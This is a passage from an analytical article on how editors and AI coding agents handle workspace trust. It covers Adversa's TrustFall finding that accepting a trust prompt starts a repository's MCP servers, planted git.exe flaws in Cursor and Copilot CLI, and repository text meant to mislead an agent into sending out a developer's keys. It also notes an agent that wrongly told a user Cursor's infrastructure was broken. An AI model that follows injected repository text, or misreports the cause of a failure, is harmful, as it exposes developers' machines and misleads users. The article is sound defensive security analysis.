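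Most of the other products focus on files that can start a program. CoCo Desktop also names the instruction file, so its trust prompt covers both execution by configuration and influence by text, the two routes in the opening example. VS Code gets the same result less directly, by turning off every agent that could read the file. Once the user trusts a folder, however, CoCo Desktop silently reloads most configuration when it changes. A changed MCP server configuration may trigger another prompt, but a changed hook or skill does not, so the user's original approval can cover a hook that a contributor writes months later.

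CoCo Desktop keeps a list of trusted folders for its Editor view and a separate list of projects for its Agent view. When a user adds and trusts a project in the Agent view, it also becomes trusted in the Editor view. Trusting a folder in the Editor view doesn't add it to the Agent view, so a developer can trust *tide-tables* for editing without making it a project for agents. Withdrawing trust in the Editor view removes the folder from both lists.

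### One folder in two tools

Most separate products have no such connection. If the developer keeps *tide-tables* in Restricted Mode in VS Code but accepts Claude Code's own prompt, the contributor's hook runs when the session begins, and the harbour lookup can start once the developer approves it separately. VS Code still shows the Restricted Mode badge, which correctly describes what VS Code is doing, but the contributor's code is already running on the same machine with the developer's permissions.

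A refusal of trust also applies only to the tool in which the developer gives it. The developer may refuse in Claude Code but trust the folder in VS Code to use the debugger. A Copilot session in VS Code can then run the contributor's hook and start the harbour lookup.

Trusting the same folder can cover different subfolders in different tools. Suppose the developer keeps *tide-tables* inside `TrustedRepos`, an ordinary folder, and trusts `TrustedRepos` in both VS Code and Claude Code. VS Code trusts *tide-tables* as a subfolder. Claude Code shows another trust prompt for it, because trusting a folder there doesn't cover Git repositories nested inside it. In Zed, the result depends on whether the developer ticked the box for all projects in the folder.

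The developer also has to withdraw trust in each tool separately. If they learn that the contributor's account was stolen and press Don't Trust in VS Code, the trust entries in `~/.claude.json` and `~/.copilot/config.json` remain. They have to remember every program in which they trusted the folder.

Some coding tools share trust decisions. IBM's Bob comes as an editor and as a command-line agent. IBM's *Workspace trust*, for the editor, and *Trusted folders*, for the command-line agent, name the same file for saved decisions, so the two versions should share them. Gemini CLI can use a decision made in another company's editor. When Google's integration connects it to an editor, Gemini CLI first checks whether the workspace is trusted there, and the editor's decision takes priority over Gemini CLI's own file. Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Codex CLI each rely on their own record.

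Suppose a developer has trusted *tide-tables* in the editor but refused to trust it in Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI uses the editor's trust decision when the integration is connected and its own saved decision when it isn't, so it can start with or without the project's settings, depending on how the developer launched it. An editor may also report a repository as trusted when no user has made that decision. VS Code trusts GitHub Codespaces automatically, so an agent that relies on VS Code's trust status could treat a repository there as approved by the user.

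When an editor and a coding agent share one trust decision, the user sees fewer prompts and can withdraw trust more easily, but trusting a folder in order to run a debugger may also let an agent start there. Separate trust lists avoid this, but they require more prompts, and refusing trust in one program doesn't restrict the others. A developer who only wants to read a repository therefore has to make sure that every tool pointed at the folder is either in its restricted state or not running.

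The table compares the products' default behaviour. Products built on VS Code can change its defaults. In 2025, for example, the popular editor Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust turned off.

| Product | In a new folder | What stays off without trust | Where the answer is kept | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Opens in Restricted Mode | Agents, terminal, tasks, debugging, some settings, many extensions | Its own list of trusted folders | Late 2026 |
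| JetBrains editors | Ask about unfamiliar projects | Build scripts and start-up tasks | Trusted locations in the editor's settings | Feature added in early 2021 |
| Zed | Opens in Restricted Mode | Project settings, tasks, debugging configurations, and language and MCP servers other than global ones | Its own record, by path and remote connection | Feature added in December 2025; current manual undated |
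| Theia | Asks | Tasks, debugging, AI features, automatic start of MCP servers, and extensions that declare no support | A list in the user's settings | May 2026 |
| Claude Code | Asks in interactive sessions | The whole interactive session; headless runs skip project allow rules but run ordinary hooks | `~/.claude.json`, by repository root | October 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Doesn't ask unless the user enables the feature | Project settings, `.env` files, all MCP servers, custom commands and automatic tool approval | `~/.gemini/trustedFolders.json`, unless a connected editor answers | August 2026 |
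| Copilot CLI | Asks | The whole interactive session; headless runs leave repository hooks off | `~/.copilot/config.json`, for permanent answers | Late 2026 |
| Codex CLI | Asks | The project's `.codex/` settings, hooks and rules | `~/.codex/config.toml` | Undated manual, current in 2026 |
| CoCo Desktop | Shows a trust button instead of the chat | The agent, with its hooks, MCP servers, skills and `AGENTS.md` | Two linked lists, one for each view | Undated manual, feature in preview in 2026 |

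## What accepting a trust prompt authorizes

When the developer trusts *tide-tables* in VS Code, the harbour lookup can start, the contributor's hook can run, and the linter's extension can switch to the repository's copy of the linter. The trust prompt lists none of these effects, but the makers of VS Code and Claude Code treat accepting it as permission for all of them. Critics object that people can't consent to something they haven't been told about.

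### The yes as the boundary

*Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, January 2026) describes attackers who put malicious commands in a repository's task file and persuaded developers to open the repository. The article set off a long argument on Hacker News, which the mirror site frontpage reproduces. Daniel Imms, a VS Code team member who posts on Hacker News as Tyriar, defended the trust prompt, arguing that Workspace Trust is the protection against these attacks and that a user who trusts a malicious folder turns off that protection.

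Imms argued that switching off one dangerous feature, such as tasks, would not protect such a user. Many of the editor's other features also run a project's code, so an attacker would use one of those instead.

VS Code's prompt included the warning that the editor's features "may automatically execute files in this folder". Several users wanted it to say "will" and to name the files. Imms answered that "may" was the most accurate word, because VS Code's core can't determine what the installed extensions will do with the folder. Another user suggested showing the warning only for folders that contain a `.vscode` subfolder. Imms replied that the Python extension runs code to provide its language features, so a repository could be dangerous without that subfolder. A repository containing only plain text could also be dangerous if the text was written to mislead an agent.

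Visual Studio Code asks extension authors to declare whether an extension needs trust, but these declarations don't list the commands it would run, which supports his point. The commenter dragonwriter added that any list could soon be wrong, since a new extension, an update or a changed file can alter what runs in a trusted folder.

Imms also defended the prompt's brevity. Before Workspace Trust, extensions and built-in features had begun to add their own warnings, and one prompt replaced them all. The team considered explaining in the prompt what Restricted Mode blocks, but decided this was too much to read and put the details in the Workspace Trust editor. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks*, he concluded that at some point users have to take responsibility for claiming to trust things they don't.

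Anthropic takes a similar position on Claude Code, but for different reasons. The fullest account of that position comes from a critic, the security company Adversa AI, which sent Anthropic a report in spring 2026. Anthropic's security team declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks that the product is supposed to withstand. In Anthropic's view, the trust prompt is the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, and a user who accepts it consents to all of it, including the MCP servers. Anthropic therefore treats a repository's ability to run code before the user answers as a flaw to fix, but considers code that runs after the user accepts to be part of the product's intended behavior.

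This rule lets researchers and developers tell clearly which reports describe a vulnerability. It also fits how programmers ordinarily work, because contributors have to trust a project's authors, as Visual Studio Code's 2021 post argued. If the developer is going to build *tide-tables* in five minutes anyway, blocking the contributor's hook until then achieves little.

But Anthropic can't rely on Imms's argument about what information the program has. Other companies and volunteers write most VS Code extensions, whereas Anthropic writes the part of Claude Code that reads a project's hooks and server definitions. Claude Code could identify which hooks and servers it is about to start before it shows the trust prompt.

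### What the four prompts told the user

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (7 May 2026) argues that accepting a general trust prompt is not informed consent. Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky built a repository that defined an MCP server and included a project setting that approved the server. He examined Claude Code 2.1.129 in detail, then tried the same approach on Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI and Cursor CLI.

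In all four, the server started as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. The model did not have to respond or choose a tool. Adversa's demonstration only opened the calculator, but an attacker could have started any program, with the user's full permissions and no sandbox.

Claude Code normally asks the user separately whether to approve a project's MCP servers. A setting in Adversa's repository let the server's author give that approval in advance on the user's behalf, leaving only the trust prompt.

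The prompts differed in how much they disclosed:

| Agent | Did the prompt mention MCP servers? | Did it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, trust the folder |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

In each case, pressing Enter once was enough. Gemini CLI gave the user the most information, but only people who have turned on its trust feature see the prompt.

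Claude Code's trust prompt disclosed more before version 2.1. It included a warning that the project's MCP file could execute code, and the user could trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled, or refuse. The newer prompt read, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and stated that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". It did not mention MCP servers or include the option to trust the folder with them disabled.

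Adversa objects that the prompt doesn't tell people what they are agreeing to, though it does not dispute Anthropic's right to decide where its boundary lies. It explains that it published the results for the other three agents, without treating them as separate vulnerabilities, because researchers have no one to privately report a problem to when it is a convention shared by several companies rather than one company's flaw.

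Adversa sells AI security services, so it benefits when companies worry about coding agents, and some of its language is too strong. It describes the result as full compromise of the machine, but the server has only the user's permissions, which are usually narrower than an administrator's. The server can still read a developer's keys and source code if they are all in that user's account.

The central finding is easier to accept because Adversa published a harmless demonstration that others can run and, by its account, Anthropic objected to the classification but not the facts. Press coverage adds less support, since SecurityWeek quoted an Adversa adviser on the four agents' identical behaviour and Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* summarized the study. Datadog Security Labs' tests in August are better evidence because they reached the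 same result by other routes, although Datadog also sells security products.

### Settings that need a second answer

Adversa also compared the settings that a project can control in Claude Code. Anthropic already recognized that some settings are too dangerous to accept from a repository on the strength of the trust prompt alone. Adversa reported the following treatment in version 2.1.129:

| Setting in the project's file | Treatment by Claude Code |
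|---|---|
| Automatic approval of the agent's built-in tools | Ignored |
| The same automatic approval while the agent plans | Ignored |
| Location of the agent's saved notes | Ignored |
| Suppression of the warning about the mode that skips permission prompts | Ignored |
| The mode that skips permission prompts | Applied only after a second warning, in red, with "No, exit" preselected |
| Approval of all the project's MCP servers | Applied after the trust prompt |
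| Approval of named MCP servers | Applied after the trust prompt |
| Permission for named tool calls | Applied after the trust prompt |

Adversa thinks Claude Code's warnings are backwards. Claude Code showed a red warning for the mode that skips permission prompts, even though the model still has to choose a harmful action before anything happens. It showed no extra warning for approving an MCP server, which is a program chosen by the repository that starts without any decision by the model. Permission for a named tool call falls between the two, because the model has to call the tool but the user gets no chance to refuse.

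Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces. On this account, the red warning is an extra layer of defence for one of them, and its absence from the other doesn't mean a boundary is missing.

This reply has some merit. If both *tide-tables* authors are honest, the harbour lookup is just a program that an honest person chose. The mode that skips permission prompts would still be dangerous, because the agent could make a mistake or follow an instruction on a web page that neither author wrote. Trusting the authors doesn't settle whether the agent should work unsupervised, so a second question is reasonable.

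If the contributor is malicious, however, Adversa's comparison holds. The server can do damage immediately, and the trust prompt is the user's only chance to stop it. In its reply, Anthropic explains why the permission mode deserves its own warning, but not why the prompt that is supposed to cover MCP servers no longer mentioned them.

The comparison isn't reliable in every detail. Adversa's table of settings shows that projects can set the permission mode behind the red warning, but its table of past fixes lists that setting as blocked for projects since an earlier version. Anthropic's documentation dates the complete block to version 2.1.257, which came after Adversa's tests, so the table of settings is probably correct. The documentation also says that a project can choose where the agent saves its notes once the user has trusted the folder, which Adversa reported as restricted. Either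 Anthropic has relaxed the restriction since May or Adversa was wrong about it. Neither discrepancy affects the finding about MCP servers.

### Separate and itemized consent

Adversa proposes three changes to Claude Code. Claude Code would ignore the last three settings in the table when they come from any file inside the project, including the one meant for the user's private overrides. It would ask about MCP servers in a separate prompt, with refusal preselected. It would also ask once about each new server, even if the user had enabled project servers in general. For all four agents, Adversa wants the prompt to list what is about to start.

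Participants in the VS Code thread also asked for more specific prompts. The commenter thebruce87m wanted the editor to name each file or script and ask permission to run it, since the general message appears even when the project has nothing to run. A malware researcher posting as 6mile wanted a specific warning about task files that contain commands. Another commenter, SAI_Peregrinus, suggested that extensions declare which kinds of file they execute. VS Code would then need to ask only if the folder contained such files, and the prompt could say that it "will" execute files instead of that it "may".

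That last suggestion answers part of Imms's objection, because the editor would get the missing information from the extensions. But an extension author who overlooked a danger would also leave it out of the declaration, and the user would get no prompt.

Adversa's proposals also have gaps. It suggests that teams who want to share MCP servers enable them in each member's personal settings. A developer who enabled all project servers this way would also approve the servers in every repository they open later. The separate prompt for each server is meant to prevent that, but Adversa would record the answer under the server's name, which the repository chooses. A second repository could reuse an approved name for a different program. Storing a hash of what the user approved, as Neovim does, would be safer because the user would have to approve any change to the server's definition.

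A list might also be of little help to someone who can't judge the items on it. In *tide-tables*, it would show a server with a name like "harbours", which sounds right for a program about tides. Adversa AI notes that an attacker would pick an ordinary name like that. Showing the command as well would help an expert, but a path to a script doesn't reveal what the script does. An attacker may also be able to hide the important part of the command. A later version of Adversa's *TrustFall* refers to another of the company's findings, in which Cursor's prompt for installing an MCP server showed the command, but the text scrolled out of the field before the user approved it.

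A list of programs can still be useful to people who can't assess them. Someone who cloned *tide-tables* to read its source code doesn't expect anything to start, and they learn otherwise from "1 server will start" even if they don't understand the server. They can also decide that they don't need it. The loss of the middle option in Claude Code therefore matters more than the loss of the warning. The old prompt let a cautious developer work with the agent and leave the harbour lookup off without first deciding whether the contributor was honest.

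No list will be complete, though. Datadog's doubts about whether manual review can catch everything also apply to a list drawn up by the agent. A list of MCP servers would omit the linter path in *tide-tables*, as well as a setting that reaches the project after the user has answered the prompt, as in an attack that Adversa described later. Imms worried in the thread about a false sense of security, and a list of two familiar names could easily create one.

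His argument supports keeping the general warning but doesn't rule out adding a list. An agent can name the hooks and servers it has found and add that the project may run other code. VS Code could list tasks and servers, which it starts itself, and leave the general warning to cover extensions.

A prompt could instead ask what a program may access. In the thread, a commenter called cookiengineer proposed running extensions in a sandbox, recording which files they open, and then asking the user about access that looks sensitive. A developer who can't read a linter's code can probably still tell that a linter doesn't need to open a password file. This question is easier to answer than one about a command, and a sandbox could enforce the answer. Building the sandbox would take much more engineering than rewording a prompt, since it would have to cover every program the project starts. Imms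 agreed with another commenter that sandboxing is valuable for AI features and mentioned an early version that users of VS Code's test releases could turn on.

Microsoft has meanwhile made trusting a folder authorize less in one case and more in another. Imms announced a plan to change the default for automatic tasks in version 1.109, and these tasks now need a second approval even in a trusted folder. MCP servers defined in a repository no longer need a second approval in a trusted folder. Both can start a program with the same permissions, so it is hard to see a principle behind the difference.

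More questions also mean more interruptions. A commenter called WorldMaker argued that people would soon learn to accept every prompt if each task and extension in each folder had its own. This objection is weaker for a single prompt that contains a list, though people might not read even that.

### What trust in the authors can cover

People often authorize others without listing every action. A developer who installs a text editor agrees to much that they will never examine, because they trust the company that made it. Similarly, a developer who trusts the people who wrote *tide-tables* can reasonably authorize a hook without reading it. Anthropic's position depends on this kind of consent.

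However, such consent covers only the kinds of actions that the user could expect from the question. VS Code's prompt does warn that files may execute automatically, but some commenters in the Hacker News thread had misunderstood it. nottorp had taken it to mean that code might run if they started a build, and mjdv hadn't realized that trusting a folder could run code without any further action. Others found the wording perfectly clear. A few comments can't establish how common the misunderstanding is, but they show that experienced users can read the warning in two ways.

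Claude Code's wording, as Adversa reported it, was less adequate. "Claude Code'll be able to" describes what the agent could do later, and "here" places it in the folder. A user could reasonably expect the agent to propose an action affecting the project. Nothing in the prompt indicated that another program would start immediately with access to everything in the user's account. Accepting the prompt therefore did more than the wording described, which is a more serious defect than leaving out a detail.

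A user can also truthfully say they created the project when someone else wrote part of it. Suppose the maintainer of *tide-tables* downloads a stranger's proposed change and starts Claude Code to review it. The maintainer did create the project, so "yes" is a truthful answer, but the stranger may have added the MCP server. The developer in our example may trust the maintainer and know nothing about the contributor, but the prompt allows only one answer for both.

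In the VS Code thread, a commenter called duped pointed out that trusting the authors is a different decision from agreeing to run their code merely by opening the folder. Someone can think the maintainer is honest and still not want the tide download to run when they open the folder, perhaps because they have a slow connection or only want to read one function.

So Anthropic's rule works better for sorting bug reports than for describing what users have agreed to. A company can say that code running after a user accepts the prompt is not a vulnerability and still have a duty to make the prompt more accurate. Consent doesn't apply to headless runs at all, because nobody answers a prompt.

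### Changes to the prompts since May 2026

Some of the prompts have changed since Adversa's study. The largest change was in VS Code, which the study didn't test. In January, Imms strongly doubted that the editor would ever open every folder in Restricted Mode, because that could cause confusion. Microsoft made this the default in June, so users now usually have at least one concrete reason to answer the prompt, but accepting it still enables everything else.

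Anthropic's documentation from October describes fuller prompts than the one Adversa saw. These prompts list permission rules and, when a user moves a session to a new folder, hooks and helper commands. This meets part of the demand for itemized consent and confirms that Claude Code can identify these items before it asks for trust. The documentation doesn't include MCP servers in either list.

In late October and early November, Anthropic made more features depend on the trust decision. Claude Code's `/ultrareview` command now checks for trust before it runs Git, and folders added to a session can register sources of plug-ins only after the user has accepted a trust prompt for them. These changes strengthen the boundary, but they also increase what a user allows by accepting the prompt. Anthropic's release notes from those two weeks list no new wording for the prompt. Under another change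 in those notes, users can no longer approve a recently blocked action if they can't read it in full, for instance because the terminal window is too short. The same rule, applied to the trust prompt, would require Claude Code to show the server's command.

Accepting a prompt is weak evidence of consent if an unrelated keypress can count as acceptance, and a release later in November fixed two faults of this kind. According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 2.1.326 corrected the trust prompt for folders inside an already trusted parent, where pressing the up arrow and then Enter had counted as a yes. It also stopped an extra press of Enter at the end of setup from making auto mode the default.

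The other agents show less change. Google's August manual describes a prompt that lists more than MCP servers, but the longer list may not be new, because Adversa recorded only whether the prompt covered the servers. Cursor's summer release notes mention its command-line trust prompt only to report a display fix, so that quitting from the prompt no longer briefly shows a message that the agent is trusting the folder. Copilot CLI lets users limit their approval to one session, but this option doesn't explain what the approval allows.

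In August, Adversa still listed its finding as declined and unfixed. It advises developers to turn off automatic approval of project MCP servers in Claude Code's managed settings, which a repository can't override, rather than wait for Anthropic. Any developer with administrator rights can do this on their own machine, but only if they already know what the prompt doesn't disclose.

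## The case for leaving the prompt off by default

Cursor is a code editor that Anysphere built on VS Code, and its main feature is coding agents. It includes Workspace Trust but ships with it turned off. According to Cursor's *Identity and Access Management*, the editor trusts all workspaces automatically with it off. A developer who opens *tide-tables* in a fresh installation sees no banner, badge or trust prompt.

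Cursor's *Agent Security* still listed this default in September 2026. By late November, Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* was advising administrators to enforce Workspace Trust by policy but mentioned no new default for everyone else.

### Approvals in place of a trust prompt

Cursor's main reason for leaving the prompt off by default is that Restricted Mode breaks the editor's AI features. In October 2025, Cursor added on its security page that the mode breaks other features people typically use the editor for. Cursor advises people to use another tool, such as a basic text editor, for repositories they don't trust.

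Leaving the trust prompt off by default makes sense if most people who open a folder in Cursor have already decided to work on it with an agent. They would accept the prompt to get the agent, so the prompt would interrupt them without changing what runs.

Cursor instead relies on the user to approve the agent's actions. According to Cursor, the agent can by default read files and edit most of the workspace without approval, but it needs approval to run a terminal command or change a configuration file. The user also has to approve each MCP connection, and then each call to one of its tools. The agent's own tools can't make arbitrary network requests.

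These approvals have some advantages over a trust prompt. The user can judge a particular command, which is easier than judging a project's authors, and Cursor asks again when the agent wants to do something else. Cursor's editor, according to its documentation, also asks separately about a server such as the harbour lookup in *tide-tables*, which VS Code doesn't do once the user trusts the folder. (Adversa tested Cursor's command-line agent, not its editor.)

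The approvals may be looser in practice than this description suggests. In June 2026, *Cursor Docs* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026), an independent log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded a new page that listed Auto-review as the default mode. According to Cursor's hardening guide, the editor in this mode runs commands that are on an approved list, runs others in a sandbox when it can, and sends the rest to an automatic classifier. The user may therefore never see a command that the security page says needs approval. Cursor calls these modes best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary.

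The sandbox is a stronger protection. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, when the sandbox was introduced on macOS, commands inside it could read most of the disk but write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and they could not use the network. If a line in `AGENTS.md` caused the agent to try to send the developer's keys to an outside address, a sandboxed command could read the keys but not send them.

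Cursor defended its position most fully in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, its July 2026 reply to a vulnerability report. The reply describes a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which repositories, prompts, MCP servers and rules to bring into the editor, and Cursor provides controls to help them. Cursor's bug bounty programme generally excludes problems that depend on a malicious file already being in the folder.

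Anthropic also makes users responsible for the repositories they accept, but it can point to a prompt that the user answered. With Cursor's default settings, the user's only decision is to open the folder, which they may do to find out whether the project is worth trusting.

### Code that runs without the agent

Requiring approval for the agent's actions can't stop code that runs without the agent. When a developer opens *tide-tables* in Cursor, the editor itself starts the tide download. No model proposes the command, so Cursor has nothing to submit for approval, and neither the classifier nor the agent's sandbox applies. The same is true of the linter path.

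Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch* reports that someone raised this gap with Cursor on GitHub as early as November 2023. According to the report, a maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default and users could turn it on, which was accurate but helped only the people who read the reply.

Imperva, a security company, published its own demonstration in September 2024. Its researchers made a project and set its PHP checker, the program the editor runs to check PHP code, to a script inside the project. The script ran as soon as the user viewed a PHP file, without the user starting a build, sending the agent a message or approving anything. VS Code's manual uses the same setting to explain why an editor needs a trust mode. Imperva contacted Cursor but had received no reply when it published.

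A year later, Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that an attacker needed even less from the user. Cursor ran an automatic task from the attacker's repository when the user opened the folder, before they had looked at any files. Restricted Mode would have blocked the task.

Cursor told Oasis that users could enable Workspace Trust, but that this disables AI and other features. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reports that the company promised to publish guidance explaining its position and how to turn the feature on. Cursor didn't mention changing the default. Oasis's page, last updated in May 2026, still listed Cursor's default configuration as affected.

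Imperva and Oasis both sell security products, so they have an interest in alarming findings, but neither demonstration depends on a subtle judgement. Tasks and program paths worked as designed, and Cursor didn't dispute that they worked this way with Workspace Trust off.

Cursor's agent needs approval before editing the workspace settings, because an agent that has followed a malicious instruction could use them to make the editor run code. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that Amazon fixed a flaw of this kind in its own editor, Kiro, where an agent could write a task file that then ran when the folder opened. But if the harmful line is already in the repository when the developer clones it, Cursor by default applies it without asking.

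Cursor has closed at least one related gap by adding an approval. Before version 3.0.0, it could run hooks from one of a project's Claude settings files without asking the user specifically about them, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-48124*. But it may lack the separate permission for automatic tasks that Microsoft added in VS Code 1.109. A user's bug report from May 2026, *Cursor agent execution timeout ("deadline_exceeded") on v3.4.20 MACBOOK*, lists the underlying VS Code version as 1.105.1, so Cursor's developers would have had to add the permission themselves.

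### A planted copy of Git

The next finding attracted more attention than the first two, but it is weaker evidence about the trust prompt. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, published in July 2026, describes how Cursor on Windows ran a program named `git.exe` from a repository's top folder. When Cursor loaded a project, it looked for Git in several places, including the project itself, and ran the copy it found there repeatedly while the project stayed open. Mindgard demonstrated this by renaming the Windows calculator to `git.exe`, which made calculator windows keep opening.

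The user only had to open the folder. The model wasn't involved, so requiring approval for the agent's actions couldn't help either. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News that VS Code doesn't do this and that Cursor introduced the behaviour after splitting from it. He thought Cursor was probably looking up "git" without a full path, which would make Windows search the current folder, but Mindgard hadn't verified this.

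Mindgard had reported the flaw in December 2025. The bug bounty programme first closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it after reproducing the problem. Mindgard asked for updates for months but heard of no fix. Cursor later admitted that it had not followed up with the researcher promptly. It still described the practical risk as limited, because the flaw affected only Windows and required a malicious program with that exact name in the project's top folder. An attacker can easily meet the second condition by publishing a repository with the file already there.

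In its July reply, Cursor described Workspace Trust as the safeguard for customers who work with potentially malicious repositories. It said Restricted Mode prevents such repositories from running code automatically. But Mindgard hadn't tested the flaw with Workspace Trust enabled, and Cursor's reply didn't include a test either.

Whether Workspace Trust would have helped depends on when Cursor looked for Git. If the search belonged to an extension that stays off in Restricted Mode, the planted program wouldn't have run until the user trusted the folder. If another part of the editor searched before checking for trust, the program would have run anyway. Mindgard's log shows that `Cursor.exe` started the program, but not which part of the editor was responsible.

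A product can have a trust prompt and still run untrusted code before showing it. In June, the security company Cymulate reported that GitHub's Copilot CLI ran a planted `git.exe` at startup, before showing its trust prompt. In September, *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) described a different Git flaw that affected several agents, including Cursor, before any trust prompt appeared. VS Code had closed that type of flaw in 2021, so a product with a trust mode can avoid this problem, but developers of other products can't assume that theirs do.

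Cursor eventually fixed how the editor searches for Git. In an August update to its statement, Cursor said the editor now starts Git from a checked, absolute path and rejects any copy inside the open folder or the folders above it. Users need version 3.13.25 or later to get the fix. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer had already found that a planted program no longer ran on a recent build, even with Workspace Trust off. A staff member confirmed there that the search had changed and called Workspace Trust "the broader control" for untrusted repositories.

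The new search protects against this flaw better than a trust prompt could have. At best, a prompt would have protected developers until they trusted the folder. Anyone who trusted *tide-tables* so they could use the agent would then have run whatever `git.exe` the repository contained, whereas the new search protects them too. The Mindgard finding is therefore mainly a reason to fix unsafe program searches. The earlier demonstrations by Imperva and Oasis are stronger evidence against Cursor's default, because they used features that Restricted Mode is documented to control.

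### How much the prompt would cost

VS Code also turns off agents in Restricted Mode, and Microsoft still keeps Workspace Trust on by default. But many people use VS Code without an agent and can read or edit in Restricted Mode with little trouble, whereas a Cursor user in an untrusted folder loses the agent, which is the main reason to choose Cursor.

But developers lose the agent only until they answer the prompt. They can trust the folder and carry on, or trust a parent folder once. Trusting a parent folder removes the protection only for the projects inside it, whereas Cursor's default removes it everywhere.

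Cursor already accepts this drawback in its command-line agent, which shows a trust prompt. In *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user complained about answering it in many different folders. A staff member suggested trusting the parent folder, and the user replied that this should work. It is odd that the command-line program shows the prompt when the editor doesn't, since people open the command-line program specifically to use an agent but might open the editor just to read.

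For a while in spring 2026, Restricted Mode broke Cursor's agents more than necessary. Staff explained in *Agent execution timed out during agent planning* that Cursor's Agents Window, which is separate from its ordinary editor window, didn't show the trust prompt, so the agent timed out in an untrusted folder. In *Shell and MCP not working properly in worktree folder in Agents window*, the agent's shell, MCP and editing tools all failed, and the model's explanation to the user was that Cursor's infrastructure was broken.

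Staff told some of these users to open the folder in the ordinary editor window, answer the prompt there and go back. They told another to turn Workspace Trust off. Cursor planned a fix for version 3.7, but one user still had trouble in that version, and staff suggested trying 3.8. None of these users said why Workspace Trust was on. The failures caused these users real trouble, but they happened because the prompt was missing. A working prompt would have shown them what was wrong and let them continue.

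Cursor's advice to use a text editor assumes that the developer already suspects the repository and knows that opening it in Cursor can run code. A trust prompt would warn developers of that risk when they open the repository, but the advice is on a security page that many users will never read. Following it also leaves developers without an agent when they most want one, because they might ask it to explain an unfamiliar codebase.

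Companies have somewhat better support than developers who work alone, who have to discover Workspace Trust on their own. Cursor's hardening guide tells administrators that they can make untrusted folders open in Restricted Mode on every employee's machine, and recommends the mode for "truly untrusted trees, not day-to-day repos". But the guide doesn't include Workspace Trust in the steps it tells administrators to take first.

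An editor centred on an agent doesn't have to make Cursor's choice. Snowflake's CoCo Desktop, also built on VS Code, blocks its chat until the user trusts the folder. Zed holds back a project's tasks and settings but leaves its agent on. In IBM's Bob, the agent keeps working in an untrusted folder but must ask before using any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic approval everywhere else. Bob also ignores the project's settings and doesn't connect to its MCP servers.

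Cursor could similarly block automatic tasks and project settings that name a program until the user trusts the folder, while leaving the agent available under the existing approvals. This wouldn't prevent prompt injection, but Cursor already accepts that risk in every folder its users open. The block would have stopped both the Imperva and Oasis demonstrations without breaking the AI features that Cursor wants to protect.

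## Whether developers use the prompt as its designers intended

Microsoft has kept Workspace Trust on by default since 2021, unlike Cursor. How much the feature protects developers depends on whether they leave it on and how they answer its trust prompt.

In Visual Studio Code's 2021 post, Dias expected developers to trust their own code and probably their employer's, hesitate over a friend's, and keep a stranger's in Restricted Mode. Dias also expected them to trust the folder that held their familiar projects, so that the prompt would rarely appear.

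### How Microsoft arrived at a blocking dialog

Before Workspace Trust, Microsoft added a separate permission prompt for each new way somebody found for a project to run code. The extension for Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with text and results, warned users that JavaScript inside a notebook could run when they opened its visualizers. A flaw in the extension for ESLint, a JavaScript linter, was more serious because it took effect as soon as the workspace loaded. To address it, the team added its first modal dialog, which blocks the rest of the editor until the user responds.

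Dias called this approach a losing battle. Users kept seeing prompts with slightly different wording, and their answer to one didn't apply to the rest of the project.

The team wanted a single trust decision to replace these prompts, and first tried to ask for it quietly. Test versions opened a folder in Restricted Mode and showed this with a mark on the settings icon or with a new security icon. Users could grant trust at any time, and the editor displayed a notification requesting it only when the editor or an extension needed it.

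People ignored the notification and didn't see the icons. Usage data showed that very few people granted trust this way. In user studies, participants whose tools had stopped working thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it.

Microsoft therefore moved the question to a modal dialog that appears when the user opens a folder. To offset the interruption, the team added a checkbox for trusting the parent folder. Interviews with developers and the team's own use of the feature had suggested that people generally keep their source code in one main folder they trust, so ticking the box once would prevent most later prompts.

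Dias reports the direction of these effects but not how many people took part in the studies, what share of them ignored the notification or how rarely they granted trust. His account is good evidence that unexplained restrictions confuse people, because the team watched it happen. It is weaker evidence for the dialog, since he gives no comparable results for the design Microsoft released.

The low rate of granting trust also doesn't show by itself whether developers use the prompt as intended. Somebody who only wants to read a project has no reason to trust it and is right to leave it in Restricted Mode. But participants in the user studies wanted their tools back and didn't know how to get them, which makes it more likely that developers stay in Restricted Mode out of confusion.

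The tests Dias describes measured whether people noticed the question and could get back to work, not whether they refused malicious folders more often than harmless ones. If every user accepted every prompt, the dialog would protect nobody but would still look successful on the team's measures.

### Accepting by habit and switching the prompt off

In October 2021, the developer dillonhafer (2021) complained that the dialog was training him to click "Yes I trust this code" repeatedly. He counted 213 entries in his projects folder. Most of the projects were older than Workspace Trust, and he had used them in VS Code for years. He thought the clicks did harm, because the editor would treat each one as a carefully considered decision when he was only trying to open his files.

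Most of the developer's answers to the trust prompt were probably correct, since he was opening projects he already knew. But the habit of clicking yes without thinking becomes dangerous when a folder comes from a stranger. VS Code stores the same answer in either case and doesn't record whether the user thought about it.

He kept all of these projects in one folder, `~/dev`, and Microsoft had added the parent-folder checkbox for users like him. He instead recommended setting the startup prompt to "never". This is safer than it sounds, because VS Code then opens untrusted folders in Restricted Mode without asking. Dias used the same setting. He trusted one folder of Microsoft code, kept everything else in a second folder, `~/scratch`, and saw no need for a dialog each time he opened something there.

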